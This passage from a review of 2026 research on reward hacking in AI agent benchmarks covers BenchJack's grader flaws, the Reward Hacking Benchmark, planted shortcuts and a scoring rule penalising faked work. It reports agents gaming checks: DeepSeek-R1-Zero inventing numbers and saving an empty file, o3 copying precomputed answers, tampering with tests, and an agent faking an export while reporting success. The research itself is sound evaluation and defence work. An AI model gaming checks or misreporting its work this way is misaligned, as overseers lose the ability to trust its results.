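Even some of the four are debatable. One kernel multiplies a running product and stops once it reaches exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. That is correct for all finite numbers and fails only if an infinity or an invalid value comes later. Another reads a list by row instead of by column, which could easily be a mistake. It passed the test because the result is an average over about a billion random values and is almost the same either way. The researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write new kernels to replace the four.

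### BenchJack: loopholes in the grading system

Better tests don't help if a submission can control how the benchmark reports their results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight kinds:

| Flaw | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Poor isolation | the agent and the grader share an environment |
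| Answers within reach | the agent can find the reference solution |
| Unsafe execution | the grader runs code or input from the agent |
| Open to persuasion | text in a submission can influence a model judge |
| Weak text matching | the right keywords earn credit |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | something easier than the task earns full marks |
| Misplaced trust | the grader believes output that the agent could have changed |
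| Excessive permissions | the agent has access that the task doesn't require |

The shop's lookup table exploits a gap in the scoring logic. Several of the other flaws could let a submission pass without even a stub.

The researchers turned the list into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark authors and built BenchJack, an automated tool that maps how a benchmark grades its tasks and scans for the eight flaws. BenchJack then tries to build a submission that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks, using only actions that an agent could take during a normal evaluation. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. It found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or a whole benchmark.

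These results show what a determined attacker could do, not how often agents do it. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, nearly all the original attacks stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of tasks it could hack fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of attacks and patches, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

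SWE-bench Verified and another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, remained highly vulnerable to attack after the first round of repairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches can't fix a design in which the agent's code and the grader run together, so benchmark developers have to separate the two. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack.

### Restricting access in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

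*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts when they could do the work honestly, and whether a more secure environment makes this less common. The tasks include processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each run gets one score for whether the result is correct and another for whether the agent exploited the evaluation.

In one task, an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The visible checker confirmed only that a model file existed and that the report contained three numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file, which is a clear evasive stub. A hidden check that recalculated the results exposed it. In another task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. Its result was correct, so only the second score recorded the shortcut.

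Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 shares R1-Zero's basic design and early training but had much less reinforcement learning, and its rate was 0.6%. The two models' later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Thaman then tried four ways of securing the environment, separately and together:

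| Change | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with strict rules for results | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of correct results barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the restrictions didn't hinder honest work. Part of the drop is automatic, because an agent can't copy answers from a file that is no longer there. The experiment therefore shows that agents had fewer opportunities to cheat, not that they became more honest. Thaman also detects exploits by applying fixed rules to a log of commands and files. In a manual check of 100 runs, the rules raised three false alarms and missed no exploits, but they could miss a new kind.

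### Planting a shortcut on purpose

An evaluator can also leave a known shortcut open and record who uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle. They gave agents a simulated file system containing a hidden solution file or game code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, agents could find a file with the opponent's instructions, or one that let them change what the opponent read. Software between the agent and the game recorded every use of these shortcuts, so nobody had to interpret transcripts to detect it.

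Across 12 models and 21 games, the average hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments, agents hacked more as the games got harder, and forbidding hacking reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it. Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won in games where it didn't hack. This is a better measure of skill than the overall win rate, but it could overstate a model's skill if the model tends to hack the games it would otherwise lose.

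The method detects only planted shortcuts. Efroni's benchmark uses the same idea for command-line tasks. A planted answer would reveal hardcoding only if it left a trace in the finished program. For example, the shop could include a file of sample prices in the project that lists 11.37 for a parcel that should cost 11. If the request tells the agent to work from the official price list and its function returns 11.37, the agent almost certainly copied the sample price.

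### Rewards that change during training

The same flaws do more harm in training, where a model can learn to exploit them. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a reward must be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what people want, and remain reliable as the model learns to exploit it. Tests meet the first and third requirements fairly well but capture only a small part of what people want. Model judges capture more of it, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers are hard to fool but too expensive to use at scale.

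The team first repaired the tasks. A model judge explored each project and assessed whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Assessing the tests was harder, and the judge did this best when it was given the real fix, with an F1 score of 81%. Bad tasks were much more common among those an earlier model had never solved, so a task that looks difficult may be unfair. Removing bad tasks should also discourage stubs, because an agent that can't pass honestly can earn a reward only by faking a solution.

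The second repair was to monitor how agents reached their solutions. Even in an environment the team had already secured, an automated review found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts, interference with the grading machinery in 8% and tampering with tests in 4%. With both repairs in place, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these two shares make up the whole score, the total fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have appeared to get worse even though its rate of clean solutions rose by half.

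For web pages, the team used an agent that clicked through the finished page in a browser. A button with no working code behind it may look fine in a screenshot but does nothing when the agent clicks it. For very long tasks, another agent inspected the whole project and compared it with the specification.

The paper's main conclusion is that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve. BenchJack's second round of attacks supports this, since repairs that stopped one attack often still allowed another. The Qwen Team's own monitoring results mostly concern copied fixes, not stubs.

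### Scoring an honest partial solution above a fake

None of these papers reports a single score that ranks an honest partial solution above a faked one. Thaman comes closest by recording an honest failure as incorrect with no exploit and a detected fake as incorrect with an exploit. But correctness is pass or fail, so partial work gets no credit. TestJack labels hacks and incomplete work separately, but it subtracts both from the solved rate in the same way. It also doesn't audit honest stubs that fail the official tests.

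A small example shows what a better score would need. Suppose the shop wants an order export with four parts: CSV files, PDF files, a date filter and delivery by email. The tests check three parts properly, but the only test for PDF is this:

```python
assert isinstance(export_orders(orders, "pdf"), bytes)
```

The PDF test checks that the function returns binary data, so an empty file passes. Two agents complete the other three parts of the task. One raises a `NotImplementedError` for PDF and reports the gap, while the other returns an empty file and reports that everything works.

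One possible score is

score = d − kf

Here d is the share of parts that work, f is the share that the agent faked, and k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 2, the results are:

| Submission | Original tests | Repaired tests | Share that works | Share minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four parts work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three work, PDF reported missing | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
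| Three work, PDF faked | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nothing works, and the agent says so | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original tests give credit for the faked export but none for the honest one. The repaired tests give neither any credit, so the honest agent scores the same as one that did no work. Partial credit raises the honest agent's score above that, but the faked export gets the same score. Only the scoring in the last column ranks all four cases sensibly.

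The penalty depends on detection. Suppose evaluators detect a faked part with probability c and otherwise count it as working. Measured in parts, the agent gains 1 if the fake goes unnoticed and loses k if it doesn't. Reporting the gap gains and loses nothing, so it is the better choice when

c > 1 / (k + 1)

To make faking worse than reporting the gap, evaluators have to catch more than a third of fakes when the penalty k is 2, and more than a tenth when k is 9. Without a penalty, faking is never worse, even if they catch every fake.

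Using a large penalty to make up for weak detection also makes false alarms more harmful. With k = 9, the agent loses ten parts' worth of credit when a judge mistakes a working part for a fake. An agent trained this way might report finished work as missing to be safe. It might do the same if the penalty also applied to ordinary bugs, since it can never be sure that its code has none. A part with an ordinary bug should earn no credit, and the penalty should require evidence of a fake, such as a PDF export that returns an empty file and a report that calls the export finished.
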